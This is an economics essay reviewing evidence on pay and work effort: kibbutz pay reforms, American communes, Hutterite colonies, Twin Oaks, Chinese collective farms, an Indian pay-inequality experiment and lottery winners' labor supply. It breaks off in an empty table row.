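Abramitzky and Lavy followed about 3,300 students from 74 kibbutzim that reformed early and 33 that reformed late. Half of the students had started tenth grade before the early reforms, and the other half started around the time of those reforms or later. Abramitzky, Lavy and Segev studied adults aged 22 to 27 in 32 early and 29 late kibbutzim, both before the early reforms and three years after them, and recorded who completed a bachelor's degree over the next four years.

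| Outcome | Level without the reform | Estimated effect of the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | 95% | +3.3 percentage points |
| Average score in final exams | 70.6 | +3.5 points |
| Earned a matriculation certificate | 55% | +4.9 percentage points (could be chance) |
| Certificate good enough for university | 52% | +6.0 percentage points (borderline) |
| Completed a bachelor's degree | 8.2% | +3.3 percentage points |
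| Completed a science degree | 2.2% | +3.8 percentage points |

The first column fits the earlier evidence that kibbutz members studied even under equal pay. Before the reform, 55 percent of students earned the matriculation certificate that Israeli universities require, compared with about 52 percent nationally a few years later.

Exam scores improved by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Several checks suggest that pay was responsible. Abramitzky and Lavy found a difference of only 0.4 points between two groups of students who had both started tenth grade before the reform. New charges for meals, electricity, laundry and health insurance might also have weakened members' sense of obligation to the kibbutz, but the effect grew to 4.5 points when the researchers accounted for these charges. Scores rose by 4.3 points among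 students who spent three years of high school under the full reform, but by only 1.2 points among those who spent them under a partial reform. We would expect this pattern if students responded to pay, although the gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

Higher family incomes probably don't explain the rise in scores. Educated parents gained most from the reform, but scores rose by about 6 points among students whose mothers had less schooling and hardly at all among other students. Students may have been responding to seeing a parent with few qualifications suddenly earn less than the neighbors.

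The long-run results are less impressive. By 2011, when the students were about 30, those from early-reforming kibbutzim were 7 percentage points more likely to have attended an academic college, but somewhat less likely to have attended a university. Their total years of education after high school had barely changed. By then, the late-reforming kibbutzim had also introduced unequal pay, so students in both groups had chosen their higher education knowing it would affect their income. The comparison therefore measures only the lasting effect of having had unequal pay during high school.

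The study of adults avoids this problem by stopping before the late kibbutzim reformed. Its main result is a simple difference-in-differences estimate. Before the reforms, young adults in the early kibbutzim were 0.5 percentage points less likely to complete a degree than those in the late ones. Afterward they were 2.9 points more likely, a relative gain of 3.4 points, or 3.3 once Abramitzky, Lavy and Segev account for people's backgrounds. This is a 40 percent increase. They got almost the same answer when they used young people in Tel Aviv as the control group, which matters because people there had no kibbutz pay reform to anticipate.

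All of the increase came from science degrees, a category that includes engineering and computer science. Humanities degrees did not change, and social science degrees fell slightly if at all. The effect was concentrated among people who had taken advanced math in high school. Their chance of completing a degree rose by 18 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for everyone else. Both men and women responded, and some women appear to have chosen science over economics or law.

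So some people in kibbutzim could have taken a science degree but did so only once it raised their pay. This is probably the clearest evidence that equal sharing had an economic cost. The study followed each person for only four years, so it cannot rule out that some only took their degrees sooner. But that would not explain why only science degrees increased. Pay seems to have influenced what people studied at least as much as whether they studied.

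### What members thought of the change

The University of Haifa's kibbutz institute has surveyed kibbutz members in most years since 1991. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues used about 14,600 responses from 240 kibbutzim to see how opinions changed when a kibbutz introduced unequal pay, compared with opinions in kibbutzim that had not yet done so.

| Members' support for | Average before the reform (1 to 5) | Estimated change |
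|---|---|---|
| Different wages for different members | 2.7 | +0.62 |
| Extra pay for overtime | 3.3 | +0.26 |
| Full privatization | 1.9 | +0.41 |
| Overall equality | 3.4 | -0.15 |
| Mutual guarantee (helping weaker members) | 3.9 | +0.17 |
| Joint ownership of land and factories | 4.0 | No clear change |

Members came to favor pay differences and became more supportive of a safety net. Full privatization remained unpopular, and most members still wanted to own the factory together. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues compare this mix of views to the social democracy of Norway and Sweden.

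There is strong evidence that support for pay differences grew. The growth began during the two years of debate before the reform, but most of it remains when measured from opinions in those two years. The evidence that support for the safety net grew is weaker. Measured from the same starting point, the increase shrinks to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, three-quarters of members already supported mutual guarantee before the reform, and there is no sign that unequal pay made them less generous.

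Members over 60 and those without an academic education came to accept market-based pay about as much as everyone else, even though they lost income. They may have benefited overall if the kibbutz did better, or they may have feared that their children would leave without the change. Not everyone accepted it, and one veteran complained that others had "stolen the kibbutz away from me".

The reform also affected how people voted. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues compared 61 kibbutzim that reformed in the year before a national election with 59 that reformed in the year after one. The left's share of the vote was 5.8 percentage points lower in the kibbutzim that reformed before the election. The whole drop came from the less socialist Takam kibbutzim. Left-wing parties had always been the kibbutzim's main allies, so members who stopped voting for them were probably not just voting for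 their own financial interests.

### Did people work harder?

No study appears to have measured members' hours or output before and after the reform. This is partly because kibbutzim pay income tax as a single unit, so the Israeli tax authority does not know what individual members earn for work inside the kibbutz. Pay records from before the reform would not have helped anyway, because members' pay did not depend on their work.

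The nearest substitute is members' own opinion. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating of their kibbutz's work ethic rose by 0.49 from 3.1, and their average rating of its economic condition rose by 0.21 from 2.9. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues call the first increase a 15 percent improvement, but this does not mean that people did 15 percent more work. These ratings, too, may reflect how members had voted.

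Still, this is better evidence than the surveys of 2003 and 2005, because it follows kibbutzim over time instead of comparing different ones at the same time. It confirms that the work ethic was weaker under equal pay, but not that the social atmosphere was better, since members' ratings of social relations did not clearly change after the reform. Perhaps kibbutzim where people got on well were more likely to keep equal pay, and unequal pay did little harm to relations in the kibbutzim that introduced it.

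Earnings figures are available only for members who worked outside the kibbutz. Among the young members in this group, those from early-reforming kibbutzim earned up to 12 percent more than those from late-reforming ones. The gap opened after the early reforms and closed after the late ones, which suggests that unequal pay caused it. But higher earnings could come from longer hours, better qualifications or a move to a better-paid employer. The kind of person who took an outside job may also have changed. By 2014, outside jobs made up about 46 percent of kibbutz employment. Some of the gain may therefore have come from members finding work that suited them better, rather than from doing more of the same work.

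Unequal pay probably improved effort somewhat and led people to acquire more marketable skills. Nobody knows how much it increased kibbutz output. Hours worked may have barely changed, and high earners may even have worked less, because they became richer and could take more free time.

### Kibbutzim in 2026

Satt (2007), in *Introducing Differential Wage Rates in the Kibbutz Economy*, used a model of worker-run firms to argue that unequal pay would stabilize the kibbutz in the short run but undermine it in the long run. The communities have survived so far, though with different rules. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's kibbutzim adapt to war, privatization, and a changing future* counts about 259 secular and 24 religious kibbutzim in 2026. Even Degania, the first kibbutz, has had unequal incomes and a safety net since 2007, and its members can own homes and cars.

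Less than 20 percent of 265 kibbutzim, or about 50 at most, still share equally, according to what seems to be the most recent estimate, by Abramitzky, Lavy and Segev. Abramitzky and Lavy note that the kibbutzim that never reformed organized a movement to revive the old values, and that many have become more successful economically and socially. These kibbutzim are therefore a poor control group for studies of the reform, but they do show that equal pay can still work for a minority of communities with enough money and conviction.

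Kibbutzim in general have become richer and more popular. Padova's *Share of Kibbutzim With Equity Above 100 Million Shekels Almost Doubles* (2026), in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that 39 percent had equity above that level in 2024, up from 20 percent in 2009. Their population has nearly doubled since 2005, and most have very long waiting lists. After 40 years without a new kibbutz, the movement plans to found more, according to Walla's *The Sword and the Sickle, 2026 Version* (2026). This has happened despite the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, which devastated several kibbutzim near Gaza.

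Unequal pay probably doesn't explain the whole recovery. Inflation may account for some of the growth in equity, and many kibbutzim now have income from renewable energy. The reasons people join the waiting lists are also unclear. Some may want the mix of private income and mutual support, while others may just want a house in the countryside. Research could help settle this, but the sociologist Avi Shnider complains in The Jerusalem Post's *How Israel's kibbutzim changed and why the communities still endure* that for the last 15 years scholars have kept describing the kibbutz of the 1970s and 1980s.

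Few of the kibbutzim that are now wealthy can have gone back to equal pay, since about 15 percent of kibbutzim shared equally in 2004 and the latest estimate is below 20 percent. This may mean that debt was not the only problem with equal pay. But the voting rule could also explain it, because members who wanted to go back would need 75 percent of the vote, as the reformers did, from people who have grown used to keeping what they earn.

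## Equal pay in other communes, collective farms and workplaces

Most kibbutz members had chosen communal life or grown up in it, worked where their neighbors could see them, and stood to lose a lot by leaving. Other groups have shared income under only some of these conditions, which helps show how much the kibbutz results depended on them.

### American communes

Americans founded well over a hundred communes in the nineteenth century. Some were religious, like those of the Shakers, celibate Christians who owned everything in common. Others were secular, like New Harmony, which the Welsh industrialist Robert Owen set up in Indiana in 1825 and which lasted about two years. In data that the anthropologist Richard Sosis collected, about 39 percent of religious communes still existed after 20 years, compared with about 6 percent of secular ones.

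Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested an explanation known as costly signaling. They recorded the rituals and restrictions that 83 of these communes imposed on their members, such as giving up alcohol or private possessions. In this theory, people show they are serious about the group by accepting such demands. Suppose communal life is worth $100 a week to anyone who joins, including people who plan to shirk. If long prayers and a ban on alcohol are a burden equivalent to $20 a week for a believer and $150 for a nonbeliever, only believers gain by joining, so the commune keeps out some likely shirkers without having to identify them.

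Communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but only if they were religious. Rees (2009), in *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail*, argues that secular members join for worldly rewards, such as living among friends they can trust, and accept demands only while the rewards outweigh them. The kibbutzim fit this argument poorly, because most were secular, asked a great deal of their members and lasted for generations. Belief in a political cause can apparently help hold a commune together, as religion does.

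The link between demands and survival is also hard to interpret. A commune that survives has more time to add rules, and people who are already committed will accept more of them. Communes also broke up over debts and quarrels, so a short life does not prove that members were lazy.

### Hutterite colonies

The Hutterites, a Christian group that began in central Europe in the sixteenth century, still share property. They moved to North America in the 1870s and now have around 500 colonies, mostly on the Canadian prairies and the northern plains of the United States. Members get housing, food and a small allowance but no wages, and colony leaders assign the work. Many colonies run large mechanized farms that sell in ordinary markets, which would be difficult if most members did little work.

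When a colony approaches about 150 people, it buys land and equipment for a new colony, and roughly half the members move there. Splitting keeps each colony small enough for everyone to see everyone else. It also creates positions of responsibility for younger men, who might otherwise wait decades to run the dairy or the machine shop.

Hutterites can leave, but they take almost nothing with them. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that members expelled from a colony for changing their religion had no right to a share of its assets. Schooling has traditionally ended at about 15, which also limits what leavers can earn. Some young people leave anyway, often before they are baptized and formally commit themselves as adults.

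Few outsiders join Hutterite colonies, despite the security they offer. Sosis's *Why aren't we all Hutterites?* addresses this by treating religious practice as a signal of commitment that is hard to fake. Daily church services are much less of a burden to someone who grew up believing in them than to a skeptic who wants free housing. The beliefs that support equal sharing among Hutterites therefore also make it difficult for other people to copy.

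### Required hours at Twin Oaks

Twin Oaks, a secular commune of roughly 100 people in rural Virginia, has shared its income since 1967. It relies less on belief and more on tracking members' work. Each member owes a weekly quota of labor credits, usually a little over 40, and an hour of work earns one credit whatever the task. Cooking, cleaning and childcare count as much as making tofu for sale, so the quota covers much of the kind of housework that the Israeli census missed. Members mostly choose their own jobs and record their own hours.

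In its early years, the commune gave extra credit for unpopular jobs, but it later switched to one credit per hour for everyone. Members who exceed the quota can save the extra hours as vacation, so their incentive to work more is free time instead of money. Because the quota is compulsory, nobody can work only a few minutes a week and stay a member in good standing.

A quota does much less to encourage people to work hard during each hour. Someone who takes three hours to clean a kitchen earns more credits than someone who does it in two. Twin Oaks relies on members' honesty and their neighbors' opinion of them to prevent this, and people who dislike it can leave. Chinese collective farms had a similar problem on a much larger scale, and their members had not volunteered.

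### Work points in China

From the late 1950s, the Chinese government organized farmers into communes. The basic unit was the production team, a group of 20 to 30 neighboring households who farmed together under a team leader and also kept small private plots. At the end of each year, the team paid its taxes, set aside money for welfare, distributed part of its income according to need and divided the rest according to work points. *Incentive Effects of Price Rises and Payment-System Changes on Chinese Agricultural Productivity* (McMillan, Whalley and Zhu, 1987) explains that members received a labor day for turning up, and that the team graded each person's skill and capacity for work to decide how many points that day was worth.

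Pay was therefore not fully equal. According to Lin (1989), in *The Household Responsibility System in China's Rural Reform*, work points could in theory even make people work too hard. Leaving aside the income distributed by need, the argument amounts to this:

reward for extra effort = (1/n) · MP + m · (1 - 1/n) · AP

Here n is the number of workers, MP is what an extra unit of effort adds to the team's income, and AP is the team's average income per unit of effort. The term m ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how fully points reflect extra effort. The first part of the sum is the worker's share of the extra output, as in a kibbutz. The second part is the income the worker takes from the rest of the team by holding a larger share of the points.

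Suppose a team has 50 identical workers, the average product (AP) is 10 yuan and the marginal product (MP) is 6 yuan. If the leader notices all extra effort (m = 1), a worker who adds 6 yuan to the team's income gains 9.92 yuan, which is too strong an incentive. If the leader notices none of it (m = 0), the same worker gains only 0.12 yuan.

Lin thinks m was usually low. Farm work is spread over several months and many fields, and bad weeding may not show until the harvest, when the weather could equally explain a poor crop. Supervision also takes time that people could spend farming. *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth* (Sun and Chen) cites an estimate that it took 10 to 20 percent of a team's labor.

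Li's *Institutions and Work Incentives in Collective Farming in Maoist China* draws on interviews with 131 former team members from 16 provinces. Interviewees recalled that under time rates, which gave everyone on a task the same points for the same hours, people broke up clods of soil properly while the leader watched but hit the clods at random when he left. Some swept their hoes over the weeds without removing them, which villagers called "flying over the grass". A few sneaked off on the way to the fields and rejoined the crowd going home.

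When the team paid by the amount done, the same villagers competed to do more. One estimated that four people could then finish what took five under time rates, although they were also more likely to work carelessly. Li uses such accounts to argue that shirking was not universal and that conditions varied greatly between villages and periods. The interviewers chose relatives, neighbors and acquaintances, who were recalling events from at least 35 years earlier, so the villager's estimate is only anecdotal.

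### The return to household farming

In 1978, a few teams in Anhui province began dividing their land among households. Under what became the household responsibility system, each household contracted to deliver a quota and make certain payments, and kept whatever else it produced, so it now received the full value of any extra output. Only 1 percent of teams had switched by the end of 1979, but 45 percent had by 1981 and 98 percent by 1983.

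Farm output grew by 26 percent between 1980 and 1983. Yet farmers reported spending fewer days on each acre.

| Crop | Labor days per acre, 1980 | Labor days per acre, 1983 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 154.8 | 100.2 | -35% |
| Rice | 201.0 | 142.8 | -29% |
| Corn | 162.6 | 108.6 | -33% |

Tractors did not make up for the drop in days worked, because farmers also plowed less land by tractor. Lin's explanation is that people worked much harder each day. If so, time spent at work can be a very poor measure of how much work people do, which is another reason not to conclude too much from the long hours that kibbutz members reported.

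Lin used differences in when provinces switched to separate the reform's effect from other changes. The 1989 paper estimates that a complete switch raised output by about 15 percent with the same land, labor, tractors and fertilizer. Since 83.5 percent of teams switched between 1980 and 1983, the reform added about 13 percent to output, or half of the total growth. *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (Lin 1992) also attributes about half of output growth between 1978 and 1984 to the reform. Higher state prices for crops also helped, mainly by encouraging farmers to use more inputs, while other market reforms had very little effect.

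Other researchers reached different figures, partly because they were explaining different outcomes. McMillan and colleagues attribute three-quarters of the growth in productivity (output for given inputs) to stronger incentives. Sun and Chen's review includes one estimate that institutional reform produced 30 percent of the growth in rice yields, and another that the new system accounted for at most 20 percent of the increase in crop value. In a study of Sichuan province, counties that switched late grew as fast as those that switched early.

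The economist Zhun Xu raised a more technical objection. Lin compared each year's harvest with the share of teams that had switched by the end of that year, so some of the harvest came before the reform that was supposed to explain it. When Xu used the previous year's share instead, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Sun and Chen also use the previous year's share but reach the opposite conclusion. They rely on droughts and floods, which pushed some provinces to adopt household farming sooner, and estimate that a complete switch raised output by roughly 30 percent. This method did not work when they adjusted for other nationwide changes each year, because the weather then explained too little of the difference in timing. They instead adjusted for crop prices and, in some versions, a steady trend, so their estimate could include the effects of other national improvements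 that came at the same time.

Household farming probably raised output substantially, but the estimate of "about half" is less certain than its fame suggests. Even if it is right, some of the gain may not have come from harder work. Anthony Tang, who discussed Lin's 1989 paper at a conference, pointed out that families could now also decide what to grow and how. Growing rural industries also gave them better uses for their time, which could explain some of the drop in labor days. Growth in grain output slowed after 1985, as one would expect if the reform gave a single large boost to effort and efficiency.

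### Forced and voluntary sharing

McMillan and colleagues calculate that Chinese farmers in the old teams worked as if they received a third of what their extra effort produced, and that their labor was about 60 percent as effective as it later became. Their model attributes all productivity growth not due to prices to effort, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem. Still, a third is a far stronger incentive than in an average kibbutz, where a member received less than a quarter of one percent. If money were all that mattered, kibbutz members should have shirked much more than the Chinese farmers.

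Unlike Chinese farmers, commune members had some choice about being there. Communes therefore show whether people who want to share can keep doing so, but they leave out almost everyone who would hate it. Chinese farm teams included whoever lived in the village, so they come closer to showing how ordinary people respond when their pay depends little on their effort. But these farmers were also poor, had to sell grain to the state at low prices and could not easily move away. Some of their reluctance to work may have come from resentment of the system rather than from the way it divided income.

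Freedom to leave has two opposite effects. In the kibbutz, it allowed productive members to go to the city. But Lin argued that it can also discourage shirking, because hard workers can threaten to withdraw and break up the group. On this view, Chinese collectives became much less productive once farmers lost the right to quit in the late 1950s. However, Sun and Chen note a study that found little evidence that farmers ever really had that right.

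The end of collective farming was not entirely voluntary either. Lin says farmers worked out the change themselves and it spread on its merits. In a strongly partisan article, *The Political Economy of Decollectivization in China*, Xu replies that the Communist Party imposed it on many places. In Zhejiang province, fewer than 40 percent of teams had switched by June 1982, but more than 90 percent had by the following April, after officials held meetings to correct "leftist errors". Xu also cites a survey in which at least a third of farmers had considerable reservations. Both accounts can be partly right, since the earliest adopters took a serious political risk and many of the last had little say.

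### When unequal pay lowers effort

The Chinese reform rewarded people for producing more. Unequal pay that gives people no reason to work harder can backfire. For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani ran a month-long experiment with manufacturing workers in India who earned a flat daily wage. They put the workers into small units whose members all made the same product, and ranked the workers by how much each had produced at the start.

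In some units, chosen at random, the more productive workers then received higher wages than the less productive ones. In others, everyone received the same wage, which was low, medium or high depending on the unit. The researchers could therefore compare two workers of the same rank and pay, one whose colleagues earned the same and one whose colleagues earned different wages. Neither could earn more by producing more, so any difference in their work had to come from the comparison with colleagues.

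Where workers could not easily tell how productive their colleagues were, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move an average worker from the 50th percentile to about the 33rd. Attendance fell by 18 percentage points. Some workers therefore resented the unequal pay enough to give up a day's wages by staying home. Workers in units with unequal pay also became worse at cooperating, even when cooperation was in their own interest.

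But when workers could clearly see that their better-paid colleagues produced more, unequal pay did no detectable harm. People apparently objected to pay gaps they could not explain. The gaps they resented and the gaps they accepted were both based on productivity, so an employer who wants to pay by merit may also have to let workers see who produces more.

Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2018), in *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, found that employees worked less hard after learning that their peers earned more than they had thought, but harder after learning the same about their managers. One possible reason is that employees can hope to earn a manager's salary one day.

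These results may help explain why the kibbutz pay reform did not noticeably damage social relations. Members had chosen the new wages themselves after a long debate, and they knew from experience who worked hard. In the Indian experiment, someone else set the wages, and the workers had only a month to get used to them.

### What the lasting groups had in common

| Group | People who share | What each member owes | What leaving involves |
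|---|---|---|---|
| Kibbutz with equal pay | About 440 on average | Full-time work, usually in an assigned job | Giving up the common property |
| Hutterite colony | Up to about 150 | Assigned work | Giving up the common property, often with little schooling |
| Twin Oaks | About 100 | A weekly quota of hours | Starting again with few savings |
| Chinese production team | 20 to 30 households | Work, recorded in points | Little chance to move away |

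Small size cannot be enough, because a Chinese team was about as small as a Hutterite colony and its members also lived next door to each other. The lasting groups all required work and did not let members decide how much to do. Members mostly accepted this because they believed in the group or at least preferred it to the alternatives. Neighbors were likely to mind when someone shirked.

Many people in the Chinese teams seem to have regarded shirking as normal. A former team leader told Li's interviewers that nearly everyone did it in the end, including his own family. The state still kept these teams going for about 20 years, far longer than New Harmony survived, so how long a group lasts is weak evidence of how well its members work unless they are free to leave. New Harmony's members were free to leave, but the community admitted almost anyone who turned up, and members soon quarreled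 over who was doing the work.

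## How much lottery winners cut back on work

Winning the lottery leaves the link between effort and pay intact, whereas Chinese farm teams and kibbutzim weakened it. A nurse who earns $30 an hour and wins $200,000 can still earn $30 an hour, so if the nurse then works less, the cause must be the income effect. Hardly anyone can plan for a win, and one person's prize is too small to change wages or prices for everyone else.

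Three studies provide most of the evidence. Imbens and colleagues studied players in Massachusetts, and Cesarini and colleagues studied players in Sweden. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) covers winners across the United States.

| | Massachusetts | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| People studied | 496 players | About 201,000 players aged 21 to 64 | 90,731 winners aged 21 to 64 |
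| Years of the prizes | 1984–1988 | 1986–2010 | 1999–2016 |
| Comparison group | Winners of small prizes | Players with the same chance of each prize | People who won later |
| Size of prizes | Median $635,000, paid over 20 years | Mostly under $1,400, but almost 1,500 of $140,000 or more | At least $30,000, with a median of about $44,000 per adult after tax |
| Headline MPE | -0.11 | -0.17 at age 20 to -0.04 at age 60 | -0.52 |

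The headline figures range from 4 to 52 cents of lost earnings per extra dollar. Much of this difference comes from how the figures were calculated, though some seems real.

### Massachusetts

The sample consists of 237 people who won a major prize and 259 season-ticket holders who won only $100 to $5,000. The median major prize paid about $32,000 a year, more than twice what the winners had been earning. Everyone in the sample shared their Social Security earnings records for the six years before and after the win.

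Fitting a straight line to earnings and prize size gives an MPE of only -0.05, but a few very large prizes pull this estimate toward zero. Someone who earned $20,000 a year, won $500,000 a year and quit would have an MPE of -0.04, because they had no more earnings to give up. When Imbens and colleagues let the effect vary with prize size, the MPE was -0.11 for the smallest prizes and -0.10 at the median. They found a larger effect among people aged 55 to 65, and no clear difference between men and women.

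Only 42 percent of the winners replied to the survey, and people with larger prizes were less likely to reply, which weakens the study. Taxes are a smaller problem. A US lottery prize counts as ordinary income, so winners paid annually may have moved into a higher tax bracket and kept less of each extra dollar they earned. This would have added a small substitution effect to the income effect.

### Sweden

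The Swedish study has the best randomization of the three. In one of its lotteries, people who had won on a scratch card went on a morning television show and drew another ticket for a prize between $7,000 and $700,000. Everyone on the show had already won once, so only the second draw separated the big winners from the small ones.

Winners' pretax earnings fell by about 1.1 percent of the prize each year. A $140,000 prize reduced earnings by about $1,500 a year, or 5.5 percent of the sample's average earnings. The drop came almost immediately and lasted more than ten years. The same prize shortened the average working week by 1.3 hours and lowered the chance of working at all by 2 percentage points. Married winners' spouses also cut back, by about half as much as the winners.

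To calculate a lifetime MPE, Cesarini and colleagues compare the prize with all the take-home pay that a winner gives up before retirement. A rough version of this takes one line. After-tax income fell by 0.576 percent of the prize each year, and the average winner was 48.6 years old, with 16.4 years left until the usual retirement age of 65:

0.576% × 16.4 = 9.4% of the prize, or an MPE of about -0.09

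The full model gives an average lifetime marginal propensity to earn (MPE) of -0.08. The yearly drop in earnings was about the same at every age, so older winners' lifetime MPE is closer to zero mainly because they have fewer working years left.

The model has to extrapolate beyond the first ten years. In a 2015 draft of the study, Cesarini and colleagues looked at winners 20 years after their win. Among those who had won before age 45, annual earnings were lower by 2.5 percent of the prize, more than twice the usual effect. This estimate is imprecise because few winners had been tracked that long, but the researchers call it a caveat to their general conclusion that wealth has modest effects. Perhaps young winners respond more over time, for example by passing up promotions.

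### The United States

Golosov and colleagues used the tax records of people who won state lotteries. Because these records do not show who bought tickets and lost, the researchers compared recent winners with people who won in later years. The two groups' earnings had followed the same trend before the recent winners won. Comparing the winners with people who never won gave almost the same result.

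In the first year after the win, winners earned about $3,600, or 10 percent, less in wages than they otherwise would have, and their wages fell slightly further after that. For every $100 of after-tax prize money, household earnings fell by $2.30 a year, compared with $1.30 in Sweden.

Golosov and colleagues treat the prize as a yearly income and find that, for each extra dollar, households cut back on work enough to earn 52 cents less. They also pay about 10 cents less in tax on their earnings, so their take-home earnings fall by roughly 42 cents and they have 58 cents more to spend.

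### Turning a prize into a yearly income

Most winners receive a lump sum, but the MPE compares yearly earnings with yearly unearned income, so researchers have to decide how much a prize is worth per year. Suppose someone wins $100,000 and then earns $1,000 a year less. If the prize is spread over 20 years, ignoring interest, it counts as $5,000 a year and the MPE is -0.2. If it is spread over 40 years, it counts as $2,500 a year, and the same drop in earnings gives an MPE of -0.4.

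Interest makes the prize worth more per year. If a winner invests a prize L at an interest rate r and uses it up in n equal yearly amounts, starting immediately, then

yearly income = L · [r / (1 + r)] / [1 - (1 + r)^-n]

For someone who wins at 44 and expects to live to 80, n is 37, and the MPE implied by a $1,000 drop in earnings varies widely with the interest rate.

| Interest rate after inflation | Yearly income from $100,000 | MPE if earnings fall by $1,000 a year |
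|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,703 | -0.37 |
| 1.5% | $3,489 | -0.29 |
| 2.5% | $4,072 | -0.25 |
| 10% | $9,366 | -0.11 |

Golosov and colleagues use a rate of 2.5 percent, close to what safe investments earned in those years. Imbens and colleagues use 10 percent, much more than most people can earn without taking large risks.

The formula also assumes that winners spread their prize evenly over the rest of their lives, and some evidence suggests that they do. Golosov and colleagues estimated winners' remaining wealth from the interest, dividends and other investment income on their tax returns, and concluded that the average winner was using about $8,300 of unearned income a year, compared with the $7,500 the formula predicts. In Sweden, people who won a lump sum cut their earnings by about as much as people who won monthly payments of the same total value.

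But these are averages, and people with smaller prizes may behave differently. Among Americans who won between $30,000 and $300,000, household earnings fell by more than $5.50 a year for every $100 of prize money. Under the formula, $100 is worth about $4.50 a year on average. Taken literally, this means these households lost more in earnings than they gained from the prize, and even after tax they used practically the whole prize to work less, which is hard to believe. If they spent the money over ten years, $100 would be worth about $11 a year and the MPE would be a more plausible -0.5. Something other than the prize may also have caused part of the fall in earnings.

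Retirement also makes the lifetime MPE closer to zero than the annual one. Suppose a 60-year-old Swede wins $100,000 and earns $1,000 a year less until retiring at 65. They give up $5,000 in total, so their lifetime MPE is -0.05. But if the prize counts as $5,000 a year until they are 80, their MPE in each working year is -0.2. The two differ because most of the prize is spread over years in which they would not have worked anyway. So the figure of -0.04 for Swedish 60-year-olds doesn't mean that they hardly reacted.

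### Why the American estimate is so much larger

Golosov and colleagues recalculated the American and Swedish results on the same basis. The Swedish figures are for someone who wins at age 30.

| Whose earnings, and the interest rate | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Household, before tax, 2.5% | -0.52 | -0.33 |
| Winner only, before tax, 2.5% | -0.43 | -0.27 |
| Winner only, before tax, 1.5% | -0.49 | -0.28 |
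| Winner only, after tax, 1.5% | -0.41 | -0.14 |

The interest rate matters little here because both studies use low ones. Tax matters much more. A Swedish winner's earnings fall by 28 cents per extra dollar, but their take-home income falls by only 14 cents, because they pay less tax and some receive more in pensions or unemployment benefits. After-tax income is the right measure of the income a winner gives up for free time, but pre-tax earnings are more useful for measuring how much less people produce, so the relevant figures are -0.52 and -0.33.

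That still leaves a large gap, and higher Swedish taxes don't explain it. In the worked example from the beginning, an extra dollar of unearned income lowers take-home pay by 60 cents, whatever the wage. Someone who pays half of each extra dollar in tax has to earn $1.20 less before tax to lower their take-home pay by 60 cents. Higher taxes should therefore make pre-tax earnings fall more in Sweden, not less.

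Differences in method may explain part of the gap between the American and Swedish estimates. Only the Swedish study could compare people who had the same chance of winning. When its researchers ignored those chances, their estimate rose by about 50%, and the American estimate is also about 50% larger than the Swedish one. This may be a coincidence, since Golosov and colleagues had a proper comparison group for the American study and found no sign that the group's earnings were following a different path from the winners' before the win.

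Americans may also really cut back more than Swedes. Full-time workers in Sweden already get five weeks of vacation, so perhaps they have less need to use their winnings for more time off. A study of Dutch winners found a drop in household earnings close to the Swedish one, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either the American figure or no effect.

The Massachusetts estimate needs different adjustments, because it covers only the winner's own earnings and counts the whole prize, including the part winners owed in tax and could not spend. When Golosov and colleagues measured their own data the same way, the MPE shrank from -0.52 to -0.24. When they also used a 10 percent interest rate, it shrank to -0.13, close to the -0.11 from Massachusetts. They conclude that the American studies agree, and that the earlier one greatly underestimated the income effect.

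The interest rate is the weakest part of this argument. The yearly value of a lump sum depends entirely on the rate, but the Massachusetts winners received yearly payments, so Imbens and colleagues needed a rate only to spread 20 years of payments over about 30 years of remaining life. If they had used 2.5 percent, their estimate would have been about -0.14, still much closer to zero than -0.24. The size of the prizes could account for the rest, because people give up less work per dollar when the prize is larger. Even without the biggest winners, the median Massachusetts prize was worth $750,000 in 2016 dollars, compared with $68,000 in the national data.

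The best summary of the two larger studies is probably an MPE between -0.3 and -0.5 for household earnings before tax. This is several times the -0.1 economists often quoted before the American results, but it still means people spend half or more of their extra income on things other than free time.

### Who cuts back, and how

In the American data, the households with the highest incomes reduced their earnings most.

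| Household income before the win | Earnings lost per extra dollar a year | Drop in the winner's chance of working, per $100,000 won |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 31 cents | 5.2 percentage points |
| Second quarter | 52 cents | 4.4 percentage points |
| Third quarter | 59 cents | 3.5 percentage points |
| Highest quarter | 67 cents | 2.3 percentage points |

Poorer winners were more than twice as likely to stop working, but each had less pay to lose. High earners more often kept working but earned less. A surgeon who takes Fridays off can give up more in earnings than a cashier who quits a part-time job. If pay roughly reflects what people produce, output would fall by more than one would expect from the number of people who quit.

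The evidence for this pattern in Sweden is weak. The best-paid third of winners cut their pre-tax earnings more than other winners did, but the difference could be due to chance, and it is smaller after tax.

For American winners' households as a whole, people who stopped working account for about 40 percent of the lost earnings. The rest comes from people who kept working but earned less. In Sweden, the share from people who stopped working is also about 40 percent in the first five years after the win, and smaller later. Shorter hours account for about four-fifths of the fall in Swedish winners' wage earnings, and lower hourly pay accounts for most of the rest.

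American winners who kept working were no more likely than before to change employer. But an extra $10,000 a year made them about 10 percent more likely to move to an employer that paid lower wages on average, and about 9 percent less likely to move to one that paid more. They may have accepted lower pay in exchange for more interesting tasks, a shorter commute or a better boss.

Self-employment among American winners fits this explanation. Winning $100,000 made employees 14 percent more likely to start earning up to $15,000 a year from a business of their own, but no more likely to start a business that earned more than that. If a lack of money had been holding back promising businesses, the prizes should have produced some larger ones. Winners seem instead to have used the money to do work they liked. Swedish winners, however, earned less from self-employment after winning, so this may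 not happen everywhere.

### Would people work if they were rich?

Most of the prizes in the American and Swedish data were too small to retire on at 40. The clearest evidence on large prizes comes from 43 people in the Massachusetts study who won more than $100,000 a year. Their average prize was $160,000 a year in 1986 dollars, about nine times what they had been earning.

| | Biggest winners | Small-prize comparison group |
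|---|---|---|
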